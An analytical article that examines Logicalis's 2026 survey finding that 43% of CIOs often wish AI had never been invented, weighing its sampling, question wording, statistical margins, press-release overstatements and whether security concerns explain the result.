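# The Logicalis survey in which 43% of CIOs often wished AI had never been invented

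## What did Logicalis report, and when?

In March 2026 Logicalis, an international IT services company, published a survey in which 43% of respondents worldwide said they "often" wish AI had never been invented. Logicalis presents the respondents as chief information officers (CIOs), the executives responsible for an organisation's information technology. The figure is striking because CIOs have to put AI to work in their companies. The survey had about 1,000 respondents, so 43% is about 430 people. Logicalis and the trade press later rounded the figure up to "almost half" or "nearly half".

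Vanson Bourne, a market research firm that Logicalis hired, surveyed the CIOs at the end of 2025. Logicalis repeated the finding on 13 April 2026 in a press release about cybersecurity, so readers could easily mistake it for the result of an April survey.

### The company and its annual report

A CIO runs an organisation's IT systems and now often makes the final decision on AI as well. In *Aproveitando o poder da IA* (2026), the Brazilian edition of Logicalis' report, 59% of respondents call themselves the final decision-maker on deploying AI. Logicalis argues that departments across a company now own parts of its AI, while responsibility for the consequences falls to the CIO.

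Logicalis is a managed service provider, an outside company that clients pay to run part of their IT. By its own account, it has more than 7,000 staff in 30 territories, over 10,000 clients and annualised revenues of $1.63 billion. It is a division of Datatec, which is listed on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange. Its line of business matters when reading its research, because the release launching the report included the finding that 94% of respondents plan to lean on managed service providers over the next two to three years (Logicalis, 2026).

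On its British and Irish web page for the report, Logicalis (2026) describes the 2026 edition as the twelfth annual one and as "our most controversial report to date". The theme changes with the industry's concerns. In Logicalis (2025), Bob Bailkoski, the group's chief executive, looked back over a decade of editions, beginning with 2014 and shadow IT, the software and devices that staff use without the IT department's knowledge. According to Alsop (2025), in *Logicalis 2025 CIO Report*, the 2025 edition also surveyed 1,000 CIOs and dealt with the return on innovation. The 2026 edition, *Harnessing AI*, discusses AI in all four of its chapters, which cover setting the agenda, building the capability to use AI at scale, security, and what comes next.

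For this edition Vanson Bourne interviewed 1,000 people in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Asia-Pacific, the United States and South America. Logicalis calls them CIOs in its headlines and "Business and IT professionals" in its note on method.

Everything Logicalis has written about the results uses the term *AI governance*, meaning the rules, controls and records by which an organisation decides which AI its people may use, who may use it and on what data. These controls include logs of what an AI system did, which auditors can inspect later, and procedures for checking its output for bias.

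*Shadow AI*, a newer form of shadow IT, refers to AI tools that employees use for work without the IT department's approval or knowledge. An employee who pastes a client's contract into a personal chatbot account is using shadow AI. *Don't let AI drive without a seatbelt* (2026), a post on Fujitsu's company blog, explains that people try unapproved tools to get tasks done faster and can leak sensitive data in the process.

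An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks through other software, such as booking a meeting, rather than only answering questions. Marcio Caputo, who heads Logicalis in Latin America, writes in the foreword to the Brazilian edition that this matters for CIOs because people can question a system that gives advice, but they have to govern one that acts. In the survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest in agents within a year.

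### One round of interviews, many announcements

Logicalis launched the report on 3 March 2026 with a global press release, and its national units issued their own versions the same week. *AI adoption creates cybersecurity blind spots for UK CIOs* (Salivio, 2026) covered a British release on security in late March. On 2 April the Irish unit announced that almost nine in ten CIOs were "learning on the go" with AI. Logicalis published its global security release, *Securing AI becomes top priority as CIOs rank AI alongside malware* (2026), on 13 April. The Australian unit presented its national findings in August, and later that month Logicalis (2026) used the survey in an Irish release on the expected growth in AI agents.

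That makes at least eight announcements in under six months, all from one set of answers. Spreading a survey out like this is ordinary public relations, but it makes the survey's date easy to mistake. The April release gives the timing of the interviews only in a note at the end. It would be wrong to call this "an April 2026 survey", because the respondents were judging AI as they knew it at the end of 2025.

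### Where the wish figure appears

Logicalis did not initially lead with the 43% figure, which does not appear in its global March release. The theme of that release is that organisations "are racing to invest in AI faster than they can manage it", and its opening numbers concern appetite for AI, pace and improvisation.

The Irish version gives the 43% figure in its first sentence. It reports that 43% of CIOs worldwide, and 38% of those in Ireland and the UK, "often" wish AI had never been invented. Sync NI carried this version under the headline *43% of Global CIOs wish AI had never been invented*, which omits "often". Knowles (2026) opened *CIOs warn AI adoption is racing ahead of governance* with the worldwide figure on 6 March, so it was public within three days of the launch.

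On the same day, Tarre (2026) reported in *UK CIOs race to adopt AI but governance lags behind* that 38% of the UK sample wished AI had not been invented "given the challenges AI presents". Enterprise Times' *Logicalis reports high AI adoption among UK CIOs* (2026) has nearly the same wording. Neither article includes the word "often", and the Irish and April releases lack the phrase about challenges. The British and Irish percentages are probably the same result for one combined group, since Logicalis runs Britain and Ireland as one unit and publishes joint statistics for them.

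In April, Logicalis moved the finding to the top of a global release but gave the number less precisely. Its first headline point included the statement that "almost half wish AI had never been invented", alongside a shortage of security skills and the blind spots (systems or data flows that a security team cannot observe) that shadow AI creates. Further down, Logicalis wrote that "just under half" "often" wish it. The 43% figure comes from the March publicity and does not appear in the April text.

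The highest figure comes from Australia. In *Australian CIOs warn AI ambition outpaces governance* (Lagonsin, 2026), Lisa Fortey, general manager of Logicalis in Australia and New Zealand, said that "more than 50 per cent of CIOs" wished AI had never been invented, and called this perhaps the "most sobering" finding. She did not say which CIOs she meant. If 43% is right, her figure cannot be true of the worldwide sample, so either it describes the Australian respondents or it is a mistake.

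The first reading is plausible, because the Australians were gloomier than the rest on other questions. Only 17% of them were extremely confident that they had the guidance and governance to manage AI well, against 36% worldwide. And 84% were not strongly confident that their AI spending had produced measurable value, against 62% worldwide. But the Australian sample must be small, because Logicalis (2026) counts just over 300 CIOs for the whole of Asia-Pacific on its regional web page. The figure of "more than 50 per cent" for Australia is therefore a rough indication at best.

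Only the British-Irish and Australian units appear to have published a national figure for the share of CIOs who wish AI had never been invented. Logicalis also publishes editions for Germany, Spain, Portugal, Brazil, Spanish-speaking America and China.

It is less clear whether the report itself includes the figure. The running text of the Brazilian edition omits it, though it gives the other headline results. The British-Irish and Asia-Pacific web pages call the report controversial but don't list the figure among their key statistics. Logicalis states that the core findings are the same in every edition and that each regional chief executive adds an introduction. Bailkoski attributes the figure to the report. It may appear in a chart or in the English text, or the press office may have taken it directly from the survey data. Some of the company's publicity gives the figure far more prominence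 than the Brazilian edition does.

### The two numbers around it

Most accounts report the 43% figure alongside two other results. 94% of respondents said their organisation's appetite for AI had increased in the previous 12 months, and 51% said their organisation was adopting AI too fast. British respondents were less likely than the worldwide sample to say adoption was too fast (36%) or that they often wished AI had never been invented (38%). Almost as many (90%) said their organisation's appetite had increased.

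If all three worldwide percentages refer to the same 1,000 people, at least 37% of them must have reported both a growing appetite for AI in their organisation and a wish that AI did not exist, because 94 and 43 add up to 137. So the wish is not confined to companies that have held back from AI. The 51% figure on pace and the 43% add up to less than 100, so those two groups might not overlap at all, though a large overlap seems likely. Logicalis has not published the cross-tabulation that would show how many people were in both.

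The press handled the three results unevenly. TechCentral.ie's *CIOs frustrated as AI frameworks fail to keep up* (2026) follows the Irish release closely, repeating whole sentences, but omits its opening finding. Quinn's *Half of CIOs Say AI Is Moving Too Fast to Manage* puts the pace of AI in its headline and the wish that AI had never been invented in its opening paragraph, giving the share as "just under half". Computer Weekly's *Logicalis*, an article for companies that sell IT, attributes the wish to "some CIOs" and describes the respondents as Logicalis's customers. The company's note on method does not support that description. It sets conditions on the size of the employer and the respondent's work, but does not require respondents to buy from Logicalis.

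### How Logicalis reads the result

No one at Logicalis has suggested that CIOs want to be rid of AI. Fortey called the finding "not a rejection of AI's potential" and attributed it to the difficulty of governing a technology that companies are adopting so quickly. Mairead Malone, who leads the Irish business, said CIOs worldwide were "sending a warning sign", but also that the benefits of AI warrant widespread adoption. In the first sentence of the Irish release, Logicalis similarly attributes the 43% to "mounting pressure on IT leadership" from adoption that is moving faster than the frameworks meant to support it.

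In *Navigating AI risk* (Bailkoski, 2026), an article for a security magazine, the chief executive denied that the wish was merely "tech fatigue" and called it "a candid admission that AI has rewritten the risk landscape". The April release is consistent with this reading. Between March and August, the company offered at least two explanations for the same answer: the strain of governing AI in general and the security risk in particular. A CIO could easily feel both. But none of these statements cites a survey question asking respondents *why* they wished AI away, so each explanation is the company's interpretation. Both also suit a firm that sells help with governance and security, and Bailkoski's advice to CIOs in the April release includes "trusted partnerships built into every AI initiative from the start".

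Neil Eke, who runs Logicalis's British and Irish business, said that the research reveals something that "isn't hesitation, but realism", and Tarre quoted him in an article that also reports the 38%. The same sentence appears in the conclusion of the Brazilian edition, where it sums up the whole survey as showing that CIOs understand they have to steer and measure AI before it brings a net benefit. Earlier in that edition, Logicalis also denies that the 51% who find adoption too fast are showing resistance or scepticism. Both statements fit a complaint about speed or missing controls better than a wish that AI did not exist, and the Brazilian edition does not mention that wish.

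## Who was asked, and how far can the 43% be trusted?

About 430 people agreed with some form of the statement that they often wish AI had never been invented. Logicalis has not published enough about the survey to show how many of them were CIOs, how Vanson Bourne found them, or exactly what they agreed to. The 43% figure is fair evidence that the feeling is common among people who manage IT, but poor evidence of how common it is among CIOs.

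### The respondents

The note on method under Logicalis's March release describes the respondents as "Business and IT professionals" and does not list being a CIO as a condition for taking part. Respondents had to work for an organisation with over 250 employees and have some involvement in digital transformation (moving a company's work onto digital systems) and cloud computing. An IT manager could qualify, and so could a finance director overseeing a move to online accounting software.

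Trade reporters give further details that differ slightly. Knowles says the employers had between 250 and 5,000 staff and that "most" respondents had a part in decisions about implementing AI. Tarre describes all of them as decision-makers involved in implementing it. Techstrong IT, an American trade site, calls them IT and business leaders. If Knowles is right, the survey left out companies with more than 5,000 staff and included some people who had no part in such decisions.

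The note may not be an exact description either. Apart from the year, it is almost word for word the same as the note under the 2025 release, which Alsop reproduces. Logicalis may have reused the text, which would explain why it defines the respondents to a survey about AI by their involvement in cloud computing. If so, the note is weak evidence of the conditions Vanson Bourne applied in late 2025.

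One clue to respondents' seniority is that 59% worldwide and, according to Lagonsin, 47% in Australia call themselves the final decision-maker on AI. The other 41% worldwide could still be CIOs, because a CIO may well share that decision with a chief executive or a board. But a mixture of CIOs and people a level or two below them would produce much the same result.

It is hard to tell whether such a mixture would raise or lower the 43%. A manager who deals with faulty AI tools every day might be more exasperated than the CIO, or less so, because the CIO has to answer to the board when something goes wrong. Logicalis's own note supports the description "43% of business and IT professionals".

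### How a research firm finds a thousand executives

To draw a random sample of the world's CIOs, a researcher would need a list of all of them, and nobody has one. Research firms that survey executives therefore tend to rely on an *opt-in panel*, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys, usually for a small reward. Members fill in a profile with their job and employer. The firm invites those who seem to fit, asks them a few screening questions, and closes the survey when it has enough completed responses from each country.

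Large surveys often draw respondents from several pools. The research company Kantar explains in *ESOMAR 37*, its answers to questions from people who buy survey samples, that members of its own panel register and then confirm (a "double opt-in"). When Kantar blends sources, the starting mix often depends on how many completed interviews each source can supply. So the make-up of a sample can depend partly on who is available.

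Vanson Bourne has its own pool of survey respondents, which it describes on its *VB Community* page as an "expert network of IT and business decision-makers". It says all members go through "several steps of verification" but does not list the steps. In *Our B2B market research services*, the firm also offers clients a wider network, "from technical roles to C-suite" (top executives), and promises "robust, representative data". Neither Vanson Bourne nor Logicalis appears to have stated which of these sources supplied the 1,000 respondents, or what the sample represents.

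Verification matters because people can make money by falsely claiming a senior job. IR Bureau, a panel company, warns on its blog that someone posing as a chief financial officer can give plausible answers to screening questions about budgets and authority. The screening records what people claim, and afterwards nobody can tell the real executives from those who exaggerated. Norstat's *B2B Data Collection from IT & Technology Decision-Makers* adds that even truthful titles can mislead, because a head of IT at a company of 50 people does a very different job from a head of IT at a multinational. Norstat, which recruits respondents for other firms, therefore selects people by the budgets and purchases they control rather than by title alone.

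*The Right Blend* (2024), by the research company Ipsos, compared suppliers of business respondents. Expert networks generally did better than panels, but none supplied only high-quality respondents. Ipsos found that business panels contain "high amounts of unqualified people", though quality varies widely between suppliers and countries. Ipsos sells the vetting it recommends, so it has a reason to stress the problem. The problem may be smaller in the Logicalis survey if Vanson Bourne used only its own verified community.

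Studies of the general public show how unreliable survey answers can be. In 2022 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked members of opt-in panels whether they held a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Among adults under 30, 12% said yes, though the true share is practically zero. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI program that fills in questionnaires and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions meant to catch careless people and bots. He published the result in November 2025, around the time Vanson Bourne was interviewing for Logicalis.

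How much dishonest respondents would distort the 43% figure depends on how they answered. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the 1,000 did not answer honestly. If they chose between yes and no at random, about 50 of them would have agreed, leaving 380 of the 900 honest respondents, or 42%. The change is small because 43% is already close to half. If all 100 agreed with every statement, the honest share would fall to 330 of 900, or 37%.

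### What Logicalis disclosed

Professional bodies ask pollsters to publish enough for outsiders to judge such problems. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) has the fullest list of what to disclose. The code shared by ESOMAR, the international association for market research, and the International Chamber of Commerce sets a more general standard, that the public should have enough basic information to assess the quality of the data and the validity of the conclusions. In Britain, the Market Research Society's *Code of Conduct 2023* (2023) binds the Society's members, its accredited company partners and the people they retain. Under the code, they should also take reasonable steps to check a client's publicity before publication, so that the client does not misreport the results.

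The table sets the main items on AAPOR's list against Logicalis's March and April releases.

| AAPOR's code asks for | Logicalis's releases give |
|---|---|
| Sponsor and research firm | Both names |
| Exact wording of questions and answer options | Nothing |
| Population studied | Business and IT professionals, employers with over 250 staff, four world regions; no list of countries |
| Source of the sample and method of recruitment | Nothing |
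| Mode (online, telephone, face to face) | "Interviewed", which could mean any of these |
| Dates of the interviews | "At the end of 2025" |
| Sample sizes and precision | 1,000 in all; no national numbers and nothing on precision |
| Weighting (adjusting results to match the population) | Nothing |
| Checks on the quality of the data | Nothing |
| Limitations | Nothing |

The releases fully meet one item out of ten and partly meet three. The Brazilian edition of the full report has no note on method or table of respondents either. Logicalis is not a polling organisation, and these codes don't bind it directly. Press releases are also short, and Vanson Bourne may well hold all the missing information, but readers have only what is in the right-hand column.

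Surveys of business people can disclose much more. For the British government's *Business data use and productivity study (wave 2)*, Ipsos questioned 3,797 business decision-makers. The technical report names the commercial database that supplied the sample, and explains that Ipsos used both telephone and web interviews and combined people from an earlier round with new recruits. The Government of Canada's standards for the online surveys it commissions include a whole chapter on what a survey report must contain. Few companies would document a marketing survey this thoroughly, but the wording of one question and a count of respondents by country would take up only a few lines.

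### The margin of error

If the 1,000 respondents were a random sample, the uncertainty would be easy to work out. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*), where *p* is the share who gave the answer and *n* is the number of respondents. For the 43% figure this gives

1.96 × √(0.43 × 0.57 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. In 95 random samples out of 100, the result would fall within 3 points of the true share, so a true value between 40% and 46% would be a reasonable conclusion.

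That calculation covers only random sampling error. It assumes that every CIO had a known chance of selection, which isn't true of an opt-in panel. If people who join panels, or who finish long questionnaires about AI, feel differently about AI from those who don't, interviewing 10,000 of them would not remove the bias. AAPOR's code accepts a measure of precision for such samples only if the pollster explains the statistical model behind it. Logicalis, to its credit, does not claim a margin of error. The 3 points are best read as the minimum uncertainty in the 43%.

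For single countries even this minimum is large. Logicalis has not published a sample size for Britain and Ireland, where 38% wished AI away. Assume there were 100 respondents there. The margin is then

1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 points, so the true share could lie anywhere from 28% to 48%, and the worldwide 43% falls well inside that range. A fairer test compares the British and Irish with everyone else. On the same assumption about 44% of the other 900 respondents wished AI away, which makes a gap of less than 6 points, and a gap of up to 10 could easily arise by chance. Britain and Ireland would need roughly 270 respondents, more than a quarter of the sample, before the gap became statistically significant. That is possible but seems unlikely in a survey that also covered the rest of Europe, the Middle East, Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Americas.

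The Australian figure of "more than 50 per cent" is no more reliable. Assuming 100 Australian respondents, a result of 51% would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, and with 50 respondents it would be nearly 14. However, 17% of Australian respondents were extremely confident of managing AI well, compared with 36% worldwide, and that difference would be statistically significant even with 50 Australian respondents. Australian CIOs may therefore be less confident about governing AI than CIOs worldwide, but the evidence that more of them often wish AI had never been invented is weak.

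The Asia-Pacific sample of just over 300 implies a margin of error of almost 6 percentage points. On its regional page, Logicalis reports that 59% of respondents there had compromised on AI governance and 78% worried about unchecked AI, compared with 62% and 76% worldwide. These differences of 3 and 2 points are within the margin of error, so they aren't good evidence that the region differs from the worldwide results.

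### What respondents agreed to

Logicalis appears not to have published the survey question. The Irish release, which Sync NI carried, includes the word "often", while Enterprise Times and Tarre include "given the challenges". Together, these wordings suggest that respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement like "Given the challenges it presents, I often wish AI had never been invented", though this is a reconstruction.

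If this wording is right, the opening clause matters because it tells respondents that AI presents challenges just before they answer. Nothing equivalent reminds them of the benefits. Someone who agrees may mean only that the challenges are serious, which few people running an IT department would deny.

The meaning of the 43% also depends on the answer scale. Surveys of this sort commonly combine "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree". If this one did, the 43% would include people who only "somewhat agree" that they "often" wish AI had never been invented, which is a mild view. Alternatively, Vanson Bourne may have asked how frequently respondents wished this, with "often" as one of the answers. The 43% would then exclude those who wish it only sometimes, and the feeling would be more widespread than the headline suggests.

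Survey questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement are prone to *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree whatever the statement says. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser demonstrated it in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one random group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, while about 57% of another random group agreed that social conditions were more to blame. The groups differed only by chance, so both majorities cannot be right. When a third group had to choose between the two views, 46% blamed individuals.

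Jon Krosnick and Presser later reviewed ten studies of this kind in the *Handbook of Survey Research* (2010). On average, 52% of people agreed with a statement while 42% disagreed with its opposite, a gap of 10 points. Correcting for an effect of that size would lower the 43% to the thirties. The tendency to agree is usually weaker among educated people, so the correction might be smaller for IT executives.

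There are signs of it in Logicalis's own series, though. In Logicalis (2025), the previous year's report, 59% of respondents believed that their security investments fully met their organisation's needs, yet 96% acknowledged that their security coverage needed improvement. At least 55% must have said both, assuming that everyone answered both questions. The more natural explanation is that many people were agreeing with each item as it came, although the two answers could be compatible if, for instance, "improvement" meant something minor.

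Some results in the 2026 survey are also so close to 100% that they can't be used to tell serious worries from slight ones. *UK CIOs warn AI adoption outpaces governance readiness* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that 96% of British respondents were concerned about leaks of sensitive information through weaknesses in AI, 95% about losing customers' trust, and 94% about damage to their reputation and legal consequences.

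These near-unanimous results also make the 43% figure more credible. People who agree with every statement would have agreed that they often wish AI had never been invented, but 57% of respondents did not. Such people can therefore make up at most 43% of the sample, and probably far less. Respondents evidently treated the wish as a stronger claim than an expression of concern.

Vanson Bourne could have measured the effect by putting the published statement to half the respondents and its reverse, "I am often glad that AI was invented", to the other half. If 43% agreed with the first and 80% with the second, the wish would look like a passing mood among people who mostly welcome AI. If only 45% agreed with the second, it would look like a settled view. Logicalis has not reported such a test.

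Even if the 43% were measured perfectly, its meaning would be unclear, because the statement can be read in very different ways. "Often" could mean every day, or whenever another department buys an AI tool without asking. People also wish for things they would not choose; for example, a commuter who often wishes cars had never been invented may still drive to work. Respondents could agree with the statement without weighing any trade-off, such as giving up AI's benefits or letting a competitor keep them. And wishing AI had "never been invented" is stranger and more sweeping than wanting a slower rollout or a smaller budget, because it concerns the whole world and its past.

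The 430 may range from respondents letting off steam after a bad week to respondents who have concluded that the world would be better without AI. The published results do not show how many were at either extreme, but one Australian result suggests that the wish is not simply a complaint about speed. Only 32% of Australian respondents thought that their organisation was adopting AI too quickly. If the "more than 50 per cent" figure describes the same people, many of them wished AI had never been invented without thinking that their own company was moving too fast.

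### How the answers hardened on the way to the public

The publicity states several results more strongly than the report does. The clearest example is about scaling AI from a successful trial to use across a whole company. In the Brazilian edition, Logicalis reports that 65% of respondents are "not strongly confident" that they can scale AI beyond pilots. In the March release, this became "two-thirds of CIOs don't believe they can scale AI beyond initial deployments". But a CIO who is fairly confident of success would count as "not strongly confident" while still believing they can scale AI.

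The British and Irish web page has a similar change. Logicalis states there that 66% of CIOs "have yet to realise any measurable business value from AI". The closest result in the Brazilian edition is that 62% worldwide are not strongly confident that their AI investments have produced measurable value, and the 66% is probably the British and Irish answer to the same question. Doubting that a benefit has been shown is different from reporting that there has been none. The web page's claim is also hard to reconcile with the coverage in Enterprise Times, which reports that 59% of British respondents named day-to-day service as an area in which AI was having the greatest impact.

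The Brazilian edition describes the same 62% as practically unchanged since 2025, but the nearest figure in the 2025 report is the 64% who acknowledged that their "next-generation technology investments" had yet to deliver returns. That category included connected devices as well as AI, and the question was about returns, not confidence. Unless Logicalis has an unpublished 2025 figure for AI alone, it is comparing answers to two different questions.

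Logicalis and others also reported a greater appetite for AI as higher spending or adoption. On its American page, Logicalis described the 94% with a greater appetite for AI as "94% of CIOs increase AI spend". Techstrong IT also wrote that 94% had increased their spending, and Quinn wrote of a "sharp increase in adoption". An organisation can be keener on AI without having spent more on it. Logicalis may have asked a separate question about spending, but it would be a coincidence if both questions had produced exactly 94%.

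Other changes come from how Logicalis groups answers on its confidence scales. In the Brazilian edition, 34% of respondents are "extremely confident" that their AI governance can keep pace with deployment. In its August release, Logicalis reported that 66% were "not fully confident" of this. The two figures add up to 100%, so the second group seems to include everyone who didn't choose the top answer. That would put very confident respondents in the same group as those with no confidence at all. The American web page describes the 39% who were extremely confident that their organisation manages AI's environmental impact as simply "confident", which makes the remaining 61% look as if they had no confidence.

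The Brazilian edition gives the share of CIOs with full visibility of their organisation's AI tools (meaning the IT department can see all the AI in use) as 27% in a large-print quotation and 37% in the text beside it. The 27% is probably a misprint, because the releases and the trade press have 37%. The Australian version of the result counts those who were "extremely confident they had full visibility". If the worldwide question had the same wording, the 37% are the people who chose the top answer, and many of the other 63% may have thought they had good visibility.

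The April release, Logicalis' *Securing AI becomes top priority* (2026), also contradicts itself. In a bullet point at the top, 57% of CIOs say that employees' use of AI endangers data security, but a few paragraphs down the share is 62%. The Brazilian edition and the Irish release both give 57% for this and 62% for the share who had compromised on AI governance, so someone seems to have copied the wrong number into the text.

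Most of these changes are small, and a busy press office could make any of them by accident. But nearly all of them make the gap between companies' ambitions for AI and their control over it look wider, by reporting more spending, less confidence, less value, less visibility or more careless employees. Dropping "often" from the 43% result, as several accounts do, has a similar effect. The text of the Brazilian edition usually gives the most careful version of a result, so it is generally the better choice when figures conflict, but it omits the 43%.

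### What Logicalis stands to gain

Logicalis sells managed services, and 94% of its respondents plan to rely on managed service providers. In the April release, 44% are turning to managed services to fill gaps in security. A survey in which CIOs feel overwhelmed by AI is therefore good advertising for the company. Computer Weekly similarly told its readers, who sell IT, that the report indicated where they could add value, by helping customers meet regulations and easing their fears about security.

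The 2025 edition shows that Logicalis uses these reports for marketing. It includes case studies of two satisfied customers, Sime and DCC, and recommends managed service providers as "valuable partners" for technology leaders. Half the respondents said they had bought security products they did not need, an awkward finding for a company that sells security. A sales argument follows on the next page, where the head of Logicalis in Portugal says that more and more customers want a specialist provider to replace their separate products with one managed service.

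There are two good reasons to doubt that Logicalis manufactured the result. An independent firm, Vanson Bourne, did the interviews, and nobody has produced evidence that it altered an answer or steered a respondent. Logicalis also sells both AI and protection from it, so it would lose revenue if the finding led clients to cancel their AI projects. In June 2026 it announced that it had become a Microsoft "Frontier Partner", alongside a specialisation in Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and presented this as a way to help organisations adopt AI at scale.

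Vanson Bourne is not owned by Logicalis, but its business is research for technology companies' marketing. In *Our story*, the company says it developed its methods for the needs of technology vendors and PR agencies, and starts by understanding the client's objectives. One client quoted on its website praises its work as an asset for "lead generation", meaning the search for new customers. None of this is improper, and a firm that invented data would soon lose its clients. But a sponsor can get a useful result without changing any answers, by helping to decide which questions to ask and which results to publicise.

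Nearly all the CIOs surveyed want more AI, and many are also anxious about it. Logicalis sells both AI and the means of controlling it, so they are close to its ideal customers. Its commercial interest is therefore a weak reason to doubt that 43% of respondents said they often wished AI had never been invented. It is a stronger reason to ask why the questionnaire included such an extreme wish, and why the result moved from the Irish publicity in March to the top of a worldwide release on security in April.

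## Did respondents wish AI away because of security risks?

Security worries probably account for some of the 43%, but the published results don't show how much. Logicalis has not published respondents' reasons or shown whether the people who reported security problems were the same people who wished AI away. Readers are likely to see security as the reason because the April release reports the wish alongside findings about cyberattacks and careless use of AI.

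### How a list of findings became an explanation

The April text does not attribute the wish to security risks. Logicalis reports that 77% of organisations had a cybersecurity incident in the past year and that 68% have raised their budgets for ransom payments and for repairing the damage after a breach. The next sentence reports the wish and opens with "Despite the opportunities presented by AI", which contrasts the wish with AI's benefits but gives no reason for it.

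Some of the coverage supplied a reason for the wish. Williams (2026), in *CIOs rank AI as a growing cyber risk, survey finds*, wrote that the result underlined the pressure on teams facing "persistent attacks and limited resources". CIO Dive, an American trade site, reported that the challenges AI poses are "significant enough" that nearly half of respondents wish it away. Bailkoski went furthest, presenting the wish as an admission about risk. A month earlier, Knowles had reported the same 43% alongside different findings, on gaps in governance, skills and visibility, with security as only one concern among several.

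### What the totals can show

Simple arithmetic limits how closely the wish and the security problems can be connected. Suppose *a*% of respondents say one thing and *b*% say another. If *a* and *b* add up to more than 100, at least the excess, *a* + *b* − 100 per cent, must have said both; otherwise, possibly nobody did. No more than *b*% can have said both, so at least *a* − *b* per cent said the first thing without the second.

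The table applies this to the 43% and the main security findings.

| Security finding | Share of respondents | Wished AI away and reported this: at least | Wished AI away without reporting this: at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself is a significant source of risk | 28% | 0 points | 15 points |
| AI has created new blind spots | 34% | 0 points | 9 points |
| AI has weakened detection of breaches | 35% | 0 points | 8 points |
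| Incident response has become slower | 41% | 0 points | 2 points |
| Employees' use of AI endangers data | 57% | 0 points | 0 points |
| No full visibility of AI tools | 63% | 6 points | 0 points |
| Had a cybersecurity incident in the past year | 77% | 20 points | 0 points |

(The 63% are those left over from the 37% who have full visibility. For employees' use of AI, the table takes the report's 57% over the 62% that also appears in the April release.)

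At least 15% of respondents, or about a third of the 43% who wished AI away, therefore did so without naming AI as a significant risk. At least 9% of respondents wished AI away but reported no new blind spots. These minimums assume that all 1,000 respondents answered every question. If Vanson Bourne put some of the security questions only to organisations that had suffered an incident, the percentages would refer to different groups and could not be subtracted from one another.

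The totals that Logicalis published are consistent with almost any relationship between naming AI as a significant risk and wishing it away. About 280 respondents named AI as a significant risk. If all of them wished it away, so did about 21% of the other 720, and the link is very strong. If the two answers were unrelated, 43% of each group wished it away, and about 120 people gave both answers. If none of the 280 wished it away, about 60% of the others did.

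The 15 points are also weaker evidence against a security explanation than they look. Respondents who left AI off the list of risks may still have reported slower responses or careless employees, so everyone who wished AI away could have reported some security problem. They could also have left AI off the list without thinking it safe. Only 33% named malware and ransomware, and 30% named phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), yet two-thirds of people who manage IT are unlikely to consider malware a minor risk. More likely, they had to pick a few items from a long list or were naming threats that had hit them.

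Logicalis could settle whether the answers go together by publishing a cross-tabulation of the wish against each security problem. Vanson Bourne must be able to produce one from the answers it already holds. Even a strong association would leave some doubt about the cause. A badly run IT department could have both slow incident response and an exasperated CIO, and people who tend to agree with any statement would push up both figures. The simplest remedy would have been to ask those who agreed with the wish why they did.

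### Australia and Britain

Without a cross-tabulation, the next best test is whether more CIOs wish AI away in countries with worse security problems. Lagonsin reports enough Australian results to try this.

| | Australia | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Wished AI had never been invented | "more than 50 per cent" | 43% |
| Had a cybersecurity incident in the past year | 75% | 77% |
| Slower incident response | 34% | 41% |
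| Employees' use of AI endangers data | 64% | 57% |
| Full visibility of AI tools | 20% | 37% |
| Extremely confident in their guidance and governance for AI | 17% | 36% |
| Not strongly confident that AI spending has produced value | 84% | 62% |
| AI adoption is too fast | 32% | 51% |

If attacks were the main reason for the wish, Australia should have more incidents or slower responses than the rest of the world, but it has neither. The differences on both measures are small enough to be chance in a sample of 100 Australians, so Australia is probably about average. The gaps are much larger, at 17 to 22 points, on confidence in governance, visibility and the value of AI spending, and they would be statistically significant even with 50 Australian respondents.

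The Australian results seem to point to governance and poor returns. But visibility is a security issue as well as a governance one, because a company that does not know which AI tools its staff use cannot tell where its data is going. The results therefore count against the explanation that CIOs are tired of being attacked, but are compatible with frustration at not knowing what is happening on their own systems.

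The British results don't fit this pattern. Fewer respondents in Britain and Ireland wished AI away (38%), but British CIOs felt less in control than others. According to IT Brief UK, 31% were extremely confident in their guidance and governance, compared with 36% worldwide, and three-quarters were only moderately confident that they had full visibility of AI tools. Milburn (2026), in *AI adoption*, adds that 61% of British CIOs said their AI strategy was not fully aligned with the business plan, compared with 54% worldwide.

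Concern about the pace of adoption doesn't explain the wish any better. Australian and British respondents were about equally likely to call adoption too fast, but fewer British respondents wished AI had never been invented. In Logicalis's regional edition, more than half of CIOs across Asia-Pacific thought adoption was too fast.

One measure, a lack of technical skills, does put the three groups in the same order as the wish. It is a barrier to AI for 93% of the Australians, 88% of the worldwide sample and 81% of the British. This match is weak evidence, because three groups can fall into six possible orders, so any one measure has a one in six chance of matching by luck. With six unrelated measures (here visibility, governance, strategy, pace, returns and skills), the chance of at least one match is about two in three.

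There are other reasons why comparing so few countries proves nothing. The Australian and British samples are probably small, and both are included in the worldwide figure they are compared with. Countries also differ in their laws, their industries and how people answer surveys, not only in their security. A pattern across countries may not hold for individuals either. Australia could have an average number of slow responses even if the Australian CIOs who had them were the ones who wished AI away.

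### What the April release left out

Logicalis reported in April that 77% of organisations had suffered an incident, "as AI-powered threats outpace defences". It did not mention that the figure had fallen from 88% in its 2025 report, *The CIO's mandate to unlock growth through technology*. The Brazilian edition of the 2026 report acknowledges the drop and calls 88% a peak, but says the problem is far from under control.

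For two random samples of 1,000, a change of more than about 3 points would be statistically significant, so a fall of 11 points is unlikely to be sampling error alone. It could still reflect a different mix of countries or companies. The series is also short. Logicalis (2024) reported that 83% of CIOs had experienced a "severe" cyberattack, but that figure can't be added to the series because the question was different.

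The survey shows fewer organisations reporting incidents, although a reader of the April release would probably assume that attacks were increasing and had turned CIOs against AI. Logicalis does not appear to have published an earlier figure for the share of CIOs who often wished AI had never been invented, so it is unclear whether that share rose or fell over the same period.

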